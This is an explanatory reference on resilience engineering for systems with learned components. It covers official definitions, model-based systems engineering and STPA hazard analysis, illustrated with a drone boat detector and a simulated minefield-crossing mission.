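# Resilience engineering for AI components in mission-critical systems: system models, STPA hazard analysis and layered defences

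## What resilience means for a system with learned parts

Resilience engineering for AI components means designing a system to keep doing its job when a learned component gets something wrong. A learned component gets its behaviour from training rather than from written rules. It might be a neural network that detects boats in camera images, or a language model that plans routes. The AI-enabled system is the learned component together with the people, hardware and ordinary software around it.

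A system is mission-critical when its failure would defeat the task it was built or bought for. Lives often depend on that task, but not always. A science satellite that cannot collect data has lost its mission even though no one was injured.

### What sets a learned component apart

Engineers can check ordinary software against a written specification of what it must do. A learned component's only specification is its set of training examples, as the National Academies argue in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). That set is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example for every possible camera image paired with every possible laser scan. Engineers therefore have to assume that the component behaves smoothly, so that an input between two known examples gets an output between theirs, but some learning algorithms do not behave that way.

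Formal methods can prove that a network withstands some narrow classes of disturbance, such as pixel changes below a fixed size, but the National Academies found that these methods do not scale to large networks. Developers therefore have to rely on testing, which cannot cover every situation.

The errors also depend heavily on conditions. Training usually minimises the average error, which favours common cases over rare ones, and it reinforces any pattern that reduces that error, even an incidental one. Researchers found that one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Suppose a boat detector misses 1% of boats in clear air and 30% in fog, and 5% of the test pictures show fog. The average miss rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 2.5%. In a month when half the pictures show fog, the rate rises to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 30%, or 15.5%, even though the network has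 not changed. Engineers call this distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the data the component receives in service.

Attackers can also fool a vision system by putting stickers on real objects, without changing its code. Because the training examples are the specification, an attacker who can alter them can alter the system's behaviour.

*Model Driven Engineering for Resilience of Systems with Black Box and AI-based Components* (Papakonstantinou, Hale and colleagues, 2022) describes both AI and human decision-makers as black boxes. Nobody can validate their decision logic, so "trust is forced". If an AI component will sometimes be wrong, and nobody can predict exactly when, the rest of the system has to be able to cope with its errors.

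### The official definitions

Several official definitions of that ability are in use, and they differ in important ways. CNSSI 4009, the glossary of the US Committee on National Security Systems, has two relevant entries that are easy to confuse. Its "resilience" entry covers preparing for and adapting to changing conditions, and withstanding and recovering rapidly from disruptions. NIST (the US National Institute of Standards and Technology) reproduces this entry in its online glossary. The better-known wording comes from a separate entry, NIST's *operational resilience*, which covers whether systems in use can "resist, absorb, and recover from or adapt to" events that threaten their part in the mission.

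*Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), published as NIST Special Publication 800-160 volume 2, deals only with systems that depend on computing. It defines cyber resiliency as the ability to foresee, withstand, recover from and adapt to trouble, whether an attack or an ordinary stress. It also assumes that a skilled attacker will get in, will stay, and may go unnoticed for months, so a design that only responds to what it detects is not enough.

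The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), in its *Resilient Systems* statement, defines resilience as the ability of an engineered system "to provide required capability when facing adversity", where adversity is anything that might degrade that capability. Brtis, Cureton and colleagues, in *System Resilience*, split this into three objectives: avoiding adversity, withstanding it and recovering from it. Some practitioners exclude avoidance and count only what a system does once adversity has begun, but the INCOSE group also counts precautions. So does the first international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026). A note in the draft, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2024), adds that the capability people require under adversity can differ from what they require on a normal day. A resilient system may therefore do less than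 usual, as long as it still does what someone decided beforehand was essential.

Definitions of resilience share the idea that a system can keep providing the required capability under adversity, whether an accident or an attack, by resisting, absorbing, recovering from or adapting to it.

### Reliability, robustness, safety and resilience

Suppose the invented boat detector is mounted on a drone that patrols a harbour. The drone is reliable if it works under stated conditions for a stated time, such as every clear night for a month. It is robust if the detector still finds boats through haze or with salt on the lens. It is safe if it does not hurt anyone or damage anything. A drone that lands whenever fog appears could be very safe, but it would leave the harbour unwatched. The drone is resilient if, when fog makes the detector fail, another part of the system detects the failure, the drone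 switches to radar and a shorter route, a person checks the doubtful contacts, and the full patrol resumes when the air clears.

The four properties overlap and can conflict. Ross and colleagues point out that a system may have to pass temporarily through an unsafe state to continue its mission or rebuild itself, depending on what its stakeholders value more. They also note that reliability analysis typically leaves out deliberate attack, so a reliability figure for the drone does not account for someone painting a boat to defeat the detector.

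The difference between reliability and resilience matters more when a system is autonomous. On a crewed ship, people notice problems and improvise. *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment* (Gorman and Payne, 2019) considers a ship with no crew, where the machinery has to detect problems and work around them. It separates disturbances, which will always occur, from disruptions, the losses of capability that may follow. It then proposes measuring how much less often disturbances become disruptions, how much capability is left at the lowest point, and how much of it returns and how fast. The proposal has not been trialled, but the measures are concrete enough to write into a requirement.

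### A second tradition

Another group of researchers uses "resilience" to mean something harder to specify as a requirement. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods came to the subject by studying people at work in risky industries, and their field uses "system" and "organisation" almost interchangeably. Fraunhofer's *System Resilience* page gives that field's definition as the intrinsic ability of a system "to adjust its functioning" before, during or after changes and disturbances, expected or not.

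In slides from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022), Woods distinguishes four meanings of resilience. The first is rebound after a shock. The second is robustness, which he limits to well-modelled disruptions. The third is graceful extensibility, the capacity to stretch near and beyond the boundaries of what a system can normally handle. The fourth is sustained adaptability, the capacity to keep doing this through repeated cycles of change. In his account, people, or some of them, supply resilient performance, often in spite of the design.

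The two traditions give people different roles. The ISO/IEC draft lists "human-in-the-loop" as one of 44 resilience techniques, while for Woods resilience comes mostly from people. The systems-engineering sense is more practical in one respect, because a team can specify a capability, a level, an adversity and a time limit, and then test for them. But someone must first think of the adversity, or at least its effects. The surprises that learned components produce are hard to list in advance, so Woods's question about who copes with the unlisted ones still applies.

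The traditions are connected. Hollnagel and Woods edited *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts* (2006), a book in their own tradition, with Nancy Leveson, whose hazard analysis systems engineers now use.

### One model, and a way of looking for trouble

Projects traditionally kept the requirements, wiring and test plan in separate documents and relied on people to spot contradictions between them. Model-based systems engineering (MBSE) puts requirements, structure, behaviour and tests into one linked model. The usual notation is SysML, the Systems Modeling Language, which grew out of UML, a diagram language for software. Engineers using SysML represent parts as blocks, draw diagrams of what flows between them and how behaviour unfolds, and add labelled links to show which block satisfies a requirement and which test verifies it.

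Most of the value of a system model is in its links. If a team retrains the boat detector, a query can return every requirement that depended on the old version and every test to repeat, but only if someone has recorded those links.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one way to find the hazards in a model like this. It is based on Leveson's account of accidents, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains STAMP through the ordinary feedback loop. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or a regulator, sends commands to something and gets feedback from it. The controller uses this feedback to form a process model, which is whatever it takes to be true of the thing it controls, and chooses its next command based on that model. In this account, safety means keeping the system's behaviour within certain constraints.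 Accidents happen when control fails to do this, and a broken part is only one possible reason.

STPA turns this into four steps. Aircraft braking, the handbook's own teaching example, shows how they run:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis. The analysts list the losses that stakeholders will not accept, such as death or a failed mission, and then the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. "Aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" is a hazard. Inverted, it becomes a constraint to enforce.
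2. Draw the control structure, with commands going down and feedback coming up. The flight crew commands an automatic brake controller, the controller commands the brakes, and wheel speeds and landing-gear switches report back.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. For each command the analysts ask when it would lead to a hazard. An older set of slides, *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, gives the four cases: a necessary command never comes, an unsafe one does, a command comes too early or too late, or it stops too soon or goes on too long.
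4. Write the loss scenarios, which are the chains of causes behind each unsafe action. These include cases where the command was right and nothing carried it out.

In the fourth step, accidents that looked baffling start to look ordinary. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev landing in Moscow in 2012. The touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, so the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not close. As a result, the thrust reversers, which the software locks in flight, stayed locked. The pilots expected reverse thrust and increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and ended up in a highway embankment.

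The control structure shows who can command and inform whom. It does not simulate the system, and a command arrow does not mean the command will be obeyed. STPA is a general-purpose method, and none of its four steps is specific to learned components, so the analyst has to supply knowledge of those components.

### When every part works as built

The older methods of hazard analysis focus on how parts fail. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers fill in a table that lists each part, how it can fail and what happens if it does. A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event down through AND and OR gates to the basic failures that could cause it. Engineers assign each basic failure a probability, then use the rules for the gates to calculate the probability of the event.

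According to Leveson and Thomas, this works only if the parts operate independently and behave the same alone as they do together, feedback loops do not matter, and analysts can consider interactions two at a time. Those assumptions suited electromechanical equipment but suit software badly. A program does not wear out at random, so a failure probability for it has no obvious meaning.

The Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is the standard illustration. Its software had to shut off the descent engines when sensitive sensors in the legs signalled touchdown. The legs produced false signals as they unfolded during descent, which was expected behaviour but was missing from the software requirements. The software began reading the sensors early to even out the load on the processor, registered a landing, and cut the engines about 40 metres up. The lander sent no data on its way down, so this account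 is the investigators' most probable cause. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces the same events around the control loop, from a leg vibration to false feedback, a process model that wrongly placed the spacecraft on the ground, and a shutdown command that would have been correct a few seconds later.

No part failed here. The sensors responded to movement, the software met its requirements, and the engines shut off on command. An analyst could add "false touchdown signal during leg deployment" as a branch of a fault tree, but would have to think of it unaided, because asking how each part might break doesn't draw attention to a healthy part. In STPA, the analyst asks when a shutdown command would be disastrous and what could make the controller give it then. Those questions lead fairly directly to the leg sensors.

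Learned components fit this pattern closely. The boat detector that misses 30% of boats in fog is running exactly as trained, and its failure rate depends on the weather as much as on the network. Adding a second copy of the detector doesn't reduce the miss rate, because two copies of one network make the same mistakes when given the same image. Together they still miss about one boat in 41 on average. A fault tree that treats the copies as independent would multiply their average miss rates, 0.0245 × 0.0245, and wrongly give about one in 1,700.

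STPA's practical advantage over older methods is less certain than its advocates suggest. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found, plus many more, at lower cost. For evidence they cite presentations at the STPA community's own workshops, and Leveson invented the method, so the lander example is a stronger argument for STPA than these comparisons.

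Engineers can still use the older tools. STPA produces scenarios and requirements but not probabilities, which an engineer may well want for a pump or a battery pack. Ross and colleagues list fault trees and failure-mode tables alongside STPA as practices that resilience work can build on. According to Gorman and Payne, a static fault tree can capture a system that follows a fixed procedure whatever happens, but a system that senses and reacts needs an analysis that follows its state over time. Autonomous systems always sense and react, so they need the second kind of analysis.

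### How the pieces came together

Leveson set out STAMP in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), and the 2018 handbook made STPA practical for project teams. The handbook claims that STPA integrates easily with MBSE and notes that it applies to security as well as safety.

The Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a university consortium sponsored by the US Department of Defense, took up both suggestions. *Secure Cyber Resilient Engineering* (Beling and McDermott, 2024) lists eight earlier SERC projects on security and mission resilience. This work produced a five-step method for deriving resilience requirements at the design stage and frameworks for testing the result. The method uses STPA-Sec, the version of STPA for losses caused on purpose. The applications include an Army surveillance drone, a pipeline, wind farms, the Army's planned long-range assault aircraft and a remotely operated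 minefield called Silverfish.

Beling and McDermott of the SERC group mainly argue that engineers should model their own system, which they know, and where possible use the same means of limiting harm and recovering, whatever the cause. For example, a system would respond to a blinded camera in the same way whether the cause was fog or a laser. Much security work instead models the adversary and tries to break the attack at some stage. The SERC slides are not about learned components, but Beling and McDermott's approach carries over naturally to them, because it can be hard to tell an attack on a learned component from an ordinary error.

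A parallel line of work at the US Naval Postgraduate School and VTT, Finland's technical research centre, focuses on learned components. The group came to them through zero trust, the security principle that no component is trusted by default, beginning with papers in 2021 and following them with the 2022 paper on black boxes. *Model Based Resilience Engineering for Design and Assessment of Mission Critical Systems* (Van Bossuyt, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2023) applies MBSE to the resilience of systems with AI parts across their whole life, using the example of a fleet of drones and uncrewed surface vessels on coastal patrol. The chapter cites no work by Leveson and nothing on STPA. SERC did combine STPA with system models, but learned components were not its topic.

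## Defining the losses and modelling the system

SERC has since begun to address learned components through the Trusted AI Challenge, a student competition sponsored by the US Army. INCOSE's *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026) describes Operation Safe Passage, the simulated mission that six university teams worked on over three semesters. The steps below use this mission as their example because it is small enough to analyse in a few pages.

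In the scenario, troops have to cross a minefield. A drone surveys the ground, and a mine detection system made up of an AI estimator and a human expert predicts which locations hold mines. An uncrewed ground vehicle drives ahead of the troops and clears the mines. The reliability of both the estimator and the expert varies with terrain, visibility and weather.

The teams could not retrain or modify the detection system they received, and its training conditions did not fully match those of the mission. Anyone who buys a learned component from a supplier is in much the same position. For the first phase, the organisers provided a ten-by-ten grid of placeholder accuracies for the estimator, ranging from 0.56 to 0.96. Accuracy is 0.94 or more at 58 of the 100 locations, but 0.57 or less at 19, which is close to chance for a yes-or-no question. Later phases replaced the grid with a simulation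 and added lethal consequences.

The scenario leaves some basic questions open. Cornejo, Salado and colleagues, who worked on the same competition, ask in *Trusted AI SE* whether the troops should wait until the whole path is clear, walk with the vehicle, or follow some distance behind it. The answer changes what can go wrong. The analysis below assumes that they follow some distance behind.

### From losses to constraints

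SERC's *Transitioning Mission Aware Concepts and Methods to Evaluate Cost/Risk Decisions for Security* (2021) argues for starting with losses rather than vulnerabilities, because early in a project nobody has settled on the components that could have those vulnerabilities. For the estimator, this means defining the losses before listing its weaknesses.

The list of losses has to come from the people who would suffer them. In an offshore wind project, Beling and McDermott ran workshops in which they asked participants to complete a sentence stating what the system does, how and towards which goals, and then asked what kept them up at night. Losses can go well beyond accidents. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to an algorithm that warns doctors of blood poisoning in premature babies. Its list of losses includes the death of an infant, but also wasted time,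 damage to a doctor's reputation and loss of patient privacy.

Three losses are enough for the minefield. These losses and the hazards and control structure that follow are this reference's own illustration and do not come from the challenge.

- **L-1:** death or injury of a person
- **L-2:** failure of the troops to cross in the time allowed
- **L-3:** loss of the drone or the ground vehicle

Operators should then rank the losses. *An Ontological Metamodel for Cyber-Physical System Safety, Security, and Resilience Coengineering* (Bakirtzis, Sherburne and colleagues, 2020) uses four grades, from unacceptable losses down to those that justify only a cheap and simple fix. L-1 would get the top grade here, and L-3 perhaps the third, since the ground vehicle is there for tasks that are too risky for the troops.

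Hazards are harder to write well. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens et al., 2026) repeats a test that the STPA handbook adds to the basic definition. A hazard must be a state to prevent, not one that the system needs to be in to do its job. The definition and this test rule out most first attempts. "There is a mine at the next location" describes the environment. "The estimator misses a mine" is a cause inside one component and belongs in a later step. "Troops are in the minefield" is a state the system needs to be in to do its job.

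Four hazards survive, and inverting each one gives a constraint.

| Hazard | Leads to | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: Troops are within blast range of an uncleared mine | L-1, L-2 | SC-1: Troops must stay out of blast range of every uncleared mine |
| H-2: The ground vehicle is on a mined location that it is treating as clear | L-2, L-3 | SC-2: The vehicle must enter a mined location only in order to clear it |
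| H-3: The time left is shorter than the time needed to clear and walk any route | L-2 | SC-3: The system must keep at least one route that fits the time left |
| H-4: Troops are in the minefield with no safe route forward or back | L-1, L-2 | SC-4: Troops must always have a safe route out |

Constraints can also cover what happens after a hazard has arisen. Senczyszyn and colleagues analyse a delivery drone that must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. A second constraint requires the system to detect when the drone comes closer than this and prevent a collision. Their example also shows how easily hazards can be left without a constraint. It lists three hazards, including failure to reach the destination and failure to recover from an excessive manoeuvre, but both of its constraints concern separation.

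SC-1 has a different problem. No one can enforce it as written, because nobody knows where all the uncleared mines are. The team has to restate it in terms of what the system can estimate, for example by allowing troops to enter only locations where the chance of a remaining mine is below an agreed limit. Cornejo and colleagues include a similar measure, a minimum likelihood that a path declared clear really is clear.

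A rough calculation shows how much the estimator can help. Suppose one location in four holds a mine, and the estimator is equally accurate on mined and clear ground. At an accuracy of 0.96, a "clear" verdict is right with probability 0.75 × 0.96 / (0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.04), or 98.6%. If errors at different locations are independent, a route of ten locations judged clear is free of mines about 87% of the time. At an accuracy of 0.56, a single "clear" verdict is right 79% of the time, compared with a 75% chance of clear ground without the estimator.

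So even in the best locations, a strict limit rules out sending troops forward based on the estimator alone. Either the ground vehicle has to cover every location first, or the system needs some other independent check. The team has reached this substantial design decision before drawing any diagrams.

### From use cases to a control structure

The meta-model in SERC's method for secure cyber resilient engineering (SCRE) defines the kinds of item a system model may contain and the links allowed between them. *Measuring Operational Resilience Pilot* (Standard and Beling, 2023) sets out the items a team adds at each step. The examples in the right-hand column are again illustrative.

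| Step | Items added to the model | In the minefield |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Operational use cases | Lead troops across the minefield |
| 1B | Activity diagrams, with blocks, connectors and signals | The drone sends images to the detection system, which sends verdicts to a route planner |
| 1C | Control structure, with control actions and feedback | The operator orders the troops to advance; the vehicle reports a location cleared |
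| 2 | Losses, hazards and hazardous actions | L-1, H-1, and an order to advance towards an uncleared mine |
| 3 | Loss scenarios, with a risk assessment | The estimator reports mined ground as clear |
| 4 | Resilience architecture and its requirements, or an assurance case | A check on "clear" verdicts before troops act on them |
| 5 | Test support scenarios | A tester feeds in false "clear" verdicts |

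In SCRE, a "hazardous action" is an unsafe control action. In step 4, for scenarios the team intends to prevent altogether, it writes an assurance case, a structured argument that they will not happen. For the other scenarios, it designs a sentinel, a monitor that can also switch the system to a fallback mode.

SCRE puts the control structure before the losses, while STPA starts with losses. The order matters less than it seems, because a single workshop in Beling and McDermott's wind project produced the use cases, control structure, losses and hazards together. Losses are still the better place to start, since the team can use them to decide which parts of the system it needs to model.

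A use case names something that people want the system to do. An activity diagram shows which parts of the system act to do it, in what order, and what messages pass between them. To build a control structure from the diagram, the analyst classifies each message as a control action if it commands the receiver to do something, or as feedback if it reports the current state. The analyst then places each part above the parts it commands. Standard and Beling point out that the activity diagram also records the normal order of events, which analysts need later when they ask whether a command could come too early, too late or out of order.

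SERC learned the value of activity diagrams on a pilot programme, the Army's long-range assault aircraft. The government gave its contractors a system model in Cameo, a commercial SysML tool, and asked them to follow STPA. Afterwards, Beling and McDermott recommended also giving contractors a detailed description of the process, the meta-model items expected at each step, and the activity diagrams.

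For the minefield, the messages sort into this control structure:

| Controller | Commands | What it controls | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission commander | Start, abort, set time and risk limits | Operator | Progress, time left |
| Operator | Accept or change the route | Route planner | Proposed route and its estimated risk |
| Operator | Advance, hold, withdraw | Troops | Position, condition |
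| Route planner | Scan a location | Drone | Position, battery level, and images by way of the detection system |
| Route planner | Drive, clear | Ground vehicle | Position, mines found, locations cleared |

The table shows that the human expert is not a fully independent check on the estimator. Cornejo and colleagues assumed that the expert judges from the drone's video and that the AI predictions also come from the drone's data, so a dirty lens would mislead both. The ground vehicle is a better check because it detects what is actually in the ground, and in their version it reports back to the expert.

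### Controller, sensor or controlled process

The estimator has no row in that table because it gives no commands. It sits in the feedback path between the drone and the route planner, so it is a sensor. Other learned components can have other roles. Rismani and colleagues also studied a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses without a human in the loop, and drew it as a controller. In their study of an image generator, they drew the model and its safety filters as controlled processes, because developers set the filters' thresholds.

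Whether an analyst models a component as a sensor or a controller affects how closely they examine it. In STPA, the analyst examines every command that a controller can give, but considers a sensor only in the last step, as a possible cause of a controller's unsafe command. An analyst who models a controller as a sensor will therefore skip the examination of its commands.

Working rules can also turn a sensor into a controller. The infant warning system is officially only advisory, but Rismani and colleagues note that if a hospital requires doctors to act on its alarms, the system constrains their decisions and effectively controls them. Similarly, if standing orders required troops to advance whenever the minefield estimator reported clear ground, its report would effectively be a command. The team should then draw the estimator as a controller, or draw two control structures if the rule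 applies only in some circumstances, such as when the expert is unavailable.

### Beliefs that sit in weights

In ordinary software, a controller's process model is a set of variables that an engineer can read. Bakirtzis and colleagues store these variables and their values in an item called a "context", and link each unsafe action to the values that make it unsafe.

Whatever a neural network has learned about swampy ground is spread across its weights, not stored in a single labelled variable. The practical answer is to keep the process model outside the network wherever possible. Cornejo and colleagues recommend separating predictions from the decision to act on them. For the minefield, this means the route planner keeps its own map. For each location, the map could record the verdict, its source, the terrain, the estimator's known accuracy on that terrain and the age of the image. An analyst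 can then state exactly what information the planner is using and how it could be wrong, without having to examine the estimator's internals.

Writing the map down also forces decisions that are easy to overlook. In the same INCOSE issue, Avi Harel describes a friendly-fire accident at Kandahar in 2001. When someone replaced the battery in a GPS unit, the unit reset and changed the waypoint from the target's position to its own. Harel attributes the accident to a design that let the unit's mode differ from what the operation required, rather than to a classic hardware or software fault. The minefield system's designers similarly have to decide what the planner's map shows after a restart, because resetting every area to "clear" could kill people, while resetting them all to "unknown" would only be a nuisance.

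Harel also argues that STPA scales badly because the number of possible states grows exponentially. In the minefield, a hundred locations that are each mined or clear have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. The analyst can't examine these one at a time and has to describe contexts by category, such as "judged clear, on terrain where the estimator is weak". This makes the work manageable, but a badly chosen category can hide a dangerous case.

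The process model can't be kept outside the network when one network does everything. Senczyszyn and colleagues trained their delivery drone by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. The network maps observations straight to actions, with no separate planner to inspect. They therefore replace the control structure with mission phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They test the network in each phase under disturbances such as sensor noise and wind, and look for statistical links between these conditions and unsafe behaviour.

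This is a reasonable way to study the network, but the tests need a trained network, whereas a team can draw a control structure before anything exists to test. The phases also leave out the people who dispatch, maintain and supervise the drone. A team could use both methods, drawing the network as a single box in an ordinary control structure and using the phase tests as evidence about what happens inside it.

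### A control structure for training

The control structure above covers the mission while it is under way, but decisions made beforehand determine much of the estimator's behaviour. The people who make those decisions are also controllers. Their commands include choosing and labelling data, starting a training run and approving a release, and their feedback consists of evaluation results and field reports. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) also counts staff training, human oversight and government regulation as controllers.

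Rismani and colleagues drew nine control structure diagrams for three systems, with separate diagrams for stages such as data collection, model development and use. They drew the system boundaries around processes rather than the model itself because developers control the data and the design but have only limited control over what the model learns from them. The diagrams showed that model developers often use a dataset that another group collected at another time, and have no way to tell that group about problems with it.

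In Operation Safe Passage, the "as-is" rule gives the teams no control link to the people who trained the estimator, so they cannot have it retrained if they find that it does badly in swamps. The planner, the operator or the ground vehicle must therefore be able to enforce every constraint that depends on the estimator. In a real purchase, the buyer may be able to negotiate some of the missing links, such as accuracy figures for each terrain, a description of the training conditions and a route for reporting failures.

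This work takes time. In Rismani and colleagues' study of the insulin system, the lead author met researchers monthly for eight months. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* warns that STPA is so labour-intensive that it suits aviation better than rapid software development, and that developers often lack the expertise.

### Storing the links and querying them

Bakirtzis and colleagues published a schema for storing the links between items in GraphQL, a language for defining and querying linked data. Every item has an identity, attributes and a list of relations to other items. Their oil pipeline example records the unsafe action "decrease route flow" as a variation of the control action "set route flow rate". The unsafe action leads to the hazard "equipment operated outside normal specification", which leads to equipment damage or lost capacity.

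A similar chain for the minefield would look like this:

| Item | Relation | Item |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: troops within blast range of an uncleared mine | leads to | L-1: death or injury |
| Order to advance towards an uncleared mine | leads to | H-1 |
| Estimator reports mined ground as clear | leads to | Order to advance towards an uncleared mine |
| R-1: the planner must not mark a location safe on the estimator's verdict alone | protects against | Estimator reports mined ground as clear |
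| T-1: feed in false "clear" verdicts and check the map | verifies | R-1 |

The 2020 schema has no item for a test, so the last row relies on step 5 of SCRE. The schema also connects a hazard to a requirement indirectly, through an unsafe action and a loss scenario, so a team that wants to trace SC-1 directly to H-1 should add that link itself.

With the links in place, a query can start at L-1, someone's death, and return every test related to it. If T-1 fails, a query in the other direction shows which losses are now less well protected. The most useful queries may be those that look for gaps, such as hazards with no constraint or requirements with no test. Bakirtzis and colleagues suggest using the link between unsafe actions and control actions to check that analysts have considered every command. A gap query on the delivery drone's published lists would have flagged the two hazards without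 constraints. But a query can only find missing links between items that someone has entered, so it cannot find a hazard that nobody thought of.

### Tool support

SysML tools are moving to version 2 of the language, which the Object Management Group (OMG), the consortium that maintains SysML, released in 2025. The US Office of Systems Engineering and Architecture's *Systems Modeling Language Version 2 Transition Guidance* (2026) highlights a standard programming interface and a machine-readable core language. Engineers can also write models as text. These features matter for hazard analysis because they let outside programs read the model and run queries like those above. Bakirtzis and colleagues used GraphQL partly because SysML models did not move reliably between vendors' tools.

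The guidance advises defence programmes to plan the change, practise on a sample model and run a pilot. SERC is itself partway through this change. In 2025 Beling and McDermott still presented their resilience extension in version 1, but were moving their test framework to version 2. *Using System Models and AI to Improve Cyber Resilience*, a talk listed by the IEEE Systems Council, proposes a shared library of SCRE design patterns in version 2, with language models to help engineers use it. According to the abstract, programmes still lack such a library, ready-made tools and training.

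The OMG standard RAAML (Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language) extends SysML with item types for STPA's losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, and with others for fault trees and failure-mode tables. This saves a team from inventing its own types. RAAML was developed around SysML version 1, so a team planning to use version 2 should first check what its tool vendor supports.

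Published attempts to put STPA into modelling tools are promising but rough. Sandia National Laboratories' *Security Inclusive Model Based System Engineering Demonstration using the MARVEL Reactor* (2024) reports that the tool's built-in risk diagram was ineffective for a small test reactor, so the engineers represented unsafe control actions as chains of functions. Sandia's follow-up, *Security Inclusive Model Based Systems Engineering Project 1* (2026), found six ways a single command to stop an engine could be unsafe. Akar, Dogan and colleagues are building STPA and a security checklist into tools such as Cameo (*Towards Productive Cyber Resilience and Safety Analysis in Model-Based Systems Engineering*, 2025). They name scale and manual work as the main barriers, and preliminary results from their prototypes suggest that analysis could take 30% less time.

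Language models may take over some of the manual work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a free tool that uses them to fill in and trace an analysis. The paper reports high accuracy on STPA models that engineers and researchers had built. This is good evidence that the tool can reduce manual entry, but agreement with existing analyses cannot show whether it would catch a hazard that the engineers had missed.

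McDermott, Beling and colleagues (2021) found in *Methods to Evaluate Cost/Technical Risk Opportunity Decisions for Security Assurance in Design* that modelling tools had limited simulation of their own and connected poorly to dedicated simulators. Engineers mostly had to move control structures by hand into the tools that prove properties of software. Version 2's programming interface should make such connections easier to build, but engineers still have to specify how each part behaves over time, and for a learned component they have to get that information from tests.

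## Tracing how a learned component can lead to a loss

Steps three and four of STPA start from commands. Our example is "declare road clear", the route planner's message to the operator that a road is free of mines. A road here is a chain of locations from one side of the minefield to the other. We assume that standing orders send the troops forward on this message unless the operator objects, so it belongs in the control structure as a command.

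### One command, four questions

The analysts ask step three's four questions about this command. The last, whether the command stops too soon or goes on too long, applies only to commands that have a duration. It applies here because a declaration stands until the planner withdraws it.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: The planner does not declare a road clear when the vehicle has cleared all of it and time is short | H-3 (too little time left to cross) |
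| Given | UCA-2: The planner declares a road clear when an uncleared mine lies on it or within blast range of it | H-1 (troops near an uncleared mine) |
| Too early, too late or out of order | UCA-3: The planner declares a road clear when the vehicle still has locations to cover | H-1 |
| | UCA-4: The planner declares a road clear many minutes after the vehicle finishes it, when time is short | H-3 |
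| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | UCA-5: The planner withdraws its declaration from a road that is still clear while troops are on it and time is short | H-3 |
| | UCA-6: The planner leaves its declaration standing after the vehicle reports a missed mine on that road | H-1 |

Each entry names the controller, the command and the context that makes it unsafe. The context is essential because, as Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, a command that was always unsafe would never be in the design. The table leaves out causes because an analyst who writes "because the estimator missed a mine" into UCA-2 will probably stop looking for other causes.

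Inverting an entry gives a constraint on the controller. For UCA-2, the planner must not declare a road clear while the chance of a mine on or near it exceeds the agreed limit. A planner that never declared any road clear would satisfy this constraint but would stop the troops from crossing. UCA-1 covers that failure, so the team has to consider both entries when setting the limit.

The number of entries grows quickly. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At the same rate, the minefield's dozen or so commands would produce about 48 unsafe control actions and 192 loss scenarios. Elizebeth and colleagues analysed flights by electric vertical take-off aircraft between London Heliport and Silverstone and found 317 unsafe control actions. They ranked these and took only the top 110 into step four,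 where they found 377 causal factors and wrote 432 requirements.

The ranking combined the severity of the loss, the controller's place in the hierarchy, and experts' scores for factors such as likelihood and ease of detection. Helicopter pilots and regulators can base such scores on long experience. Nobody has that experience with a newly trained mine estimator, so ranking by severity is safer there. A team that drops entries because they seem unlikely could easily drop the wrong ones.

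### Tracing UCA-2 back through the loop

UCA-2 is a sensible entry to trace first because it can kill people. A useful checklist comes from the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that supports US space programmes. *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) lists 21 things that can go wrong in a control loop. Four are the types of unsafe control action, eight are reasons why a controller might give an unsafe command, and nine concern what happens to a command after the controller sends it.

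Suppose the planner declares a ten-location road clear, and there is a mine at the seventh location, in a swamp.

The analysis starts with the planner's process model, its map, which shows the seventh location as clear. The planner may have recorded the estimator's output as a fact, or dropped a later report from the vehicle because it arrived during a recalculation. The map can also be wrong about the equipment. It might list the estimator's accuracy in swamps as 0.94 when the true figure is 0.56. Crombie and Byrne list wrong beliefs about states separately from wrong beliefs about capabilities, and the second kind is easy to acquire when somebody else trained the component.

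The next step is to check the feedback used to build the map, some of which may be missing. If the vehicle's "mine found" message is lost and the planner treats silence as "nothing found", the map will be wrong even though both machines worked as specified. Feedback can also be misleading, which is harder to notice. An estimator that can only output "mined" or "clear" has to give one of them even for a black image from a covered lens. Unless the estimator can also report "unknown", the planner can't tell whether a result is meaningful.

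The planner can also receive accurate information and apply a bad rule to it. Suppose it declares a road clear when the average chance of a mine per location is below 5%. On a road with ten locations, the seventh has a 40% chance and the other nine have a 1% chance each. The average is 4.9%, so the planner declares the road clear. But if the locations are independent, the chance of at least one mine on the road is 1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.6, or about 45%. In ordinary software, a reviewer could find this mistake by reading the rule. If the planner is itself a trained network, there is no written rule, and the team has to find the mistake from the planner's behaviour.

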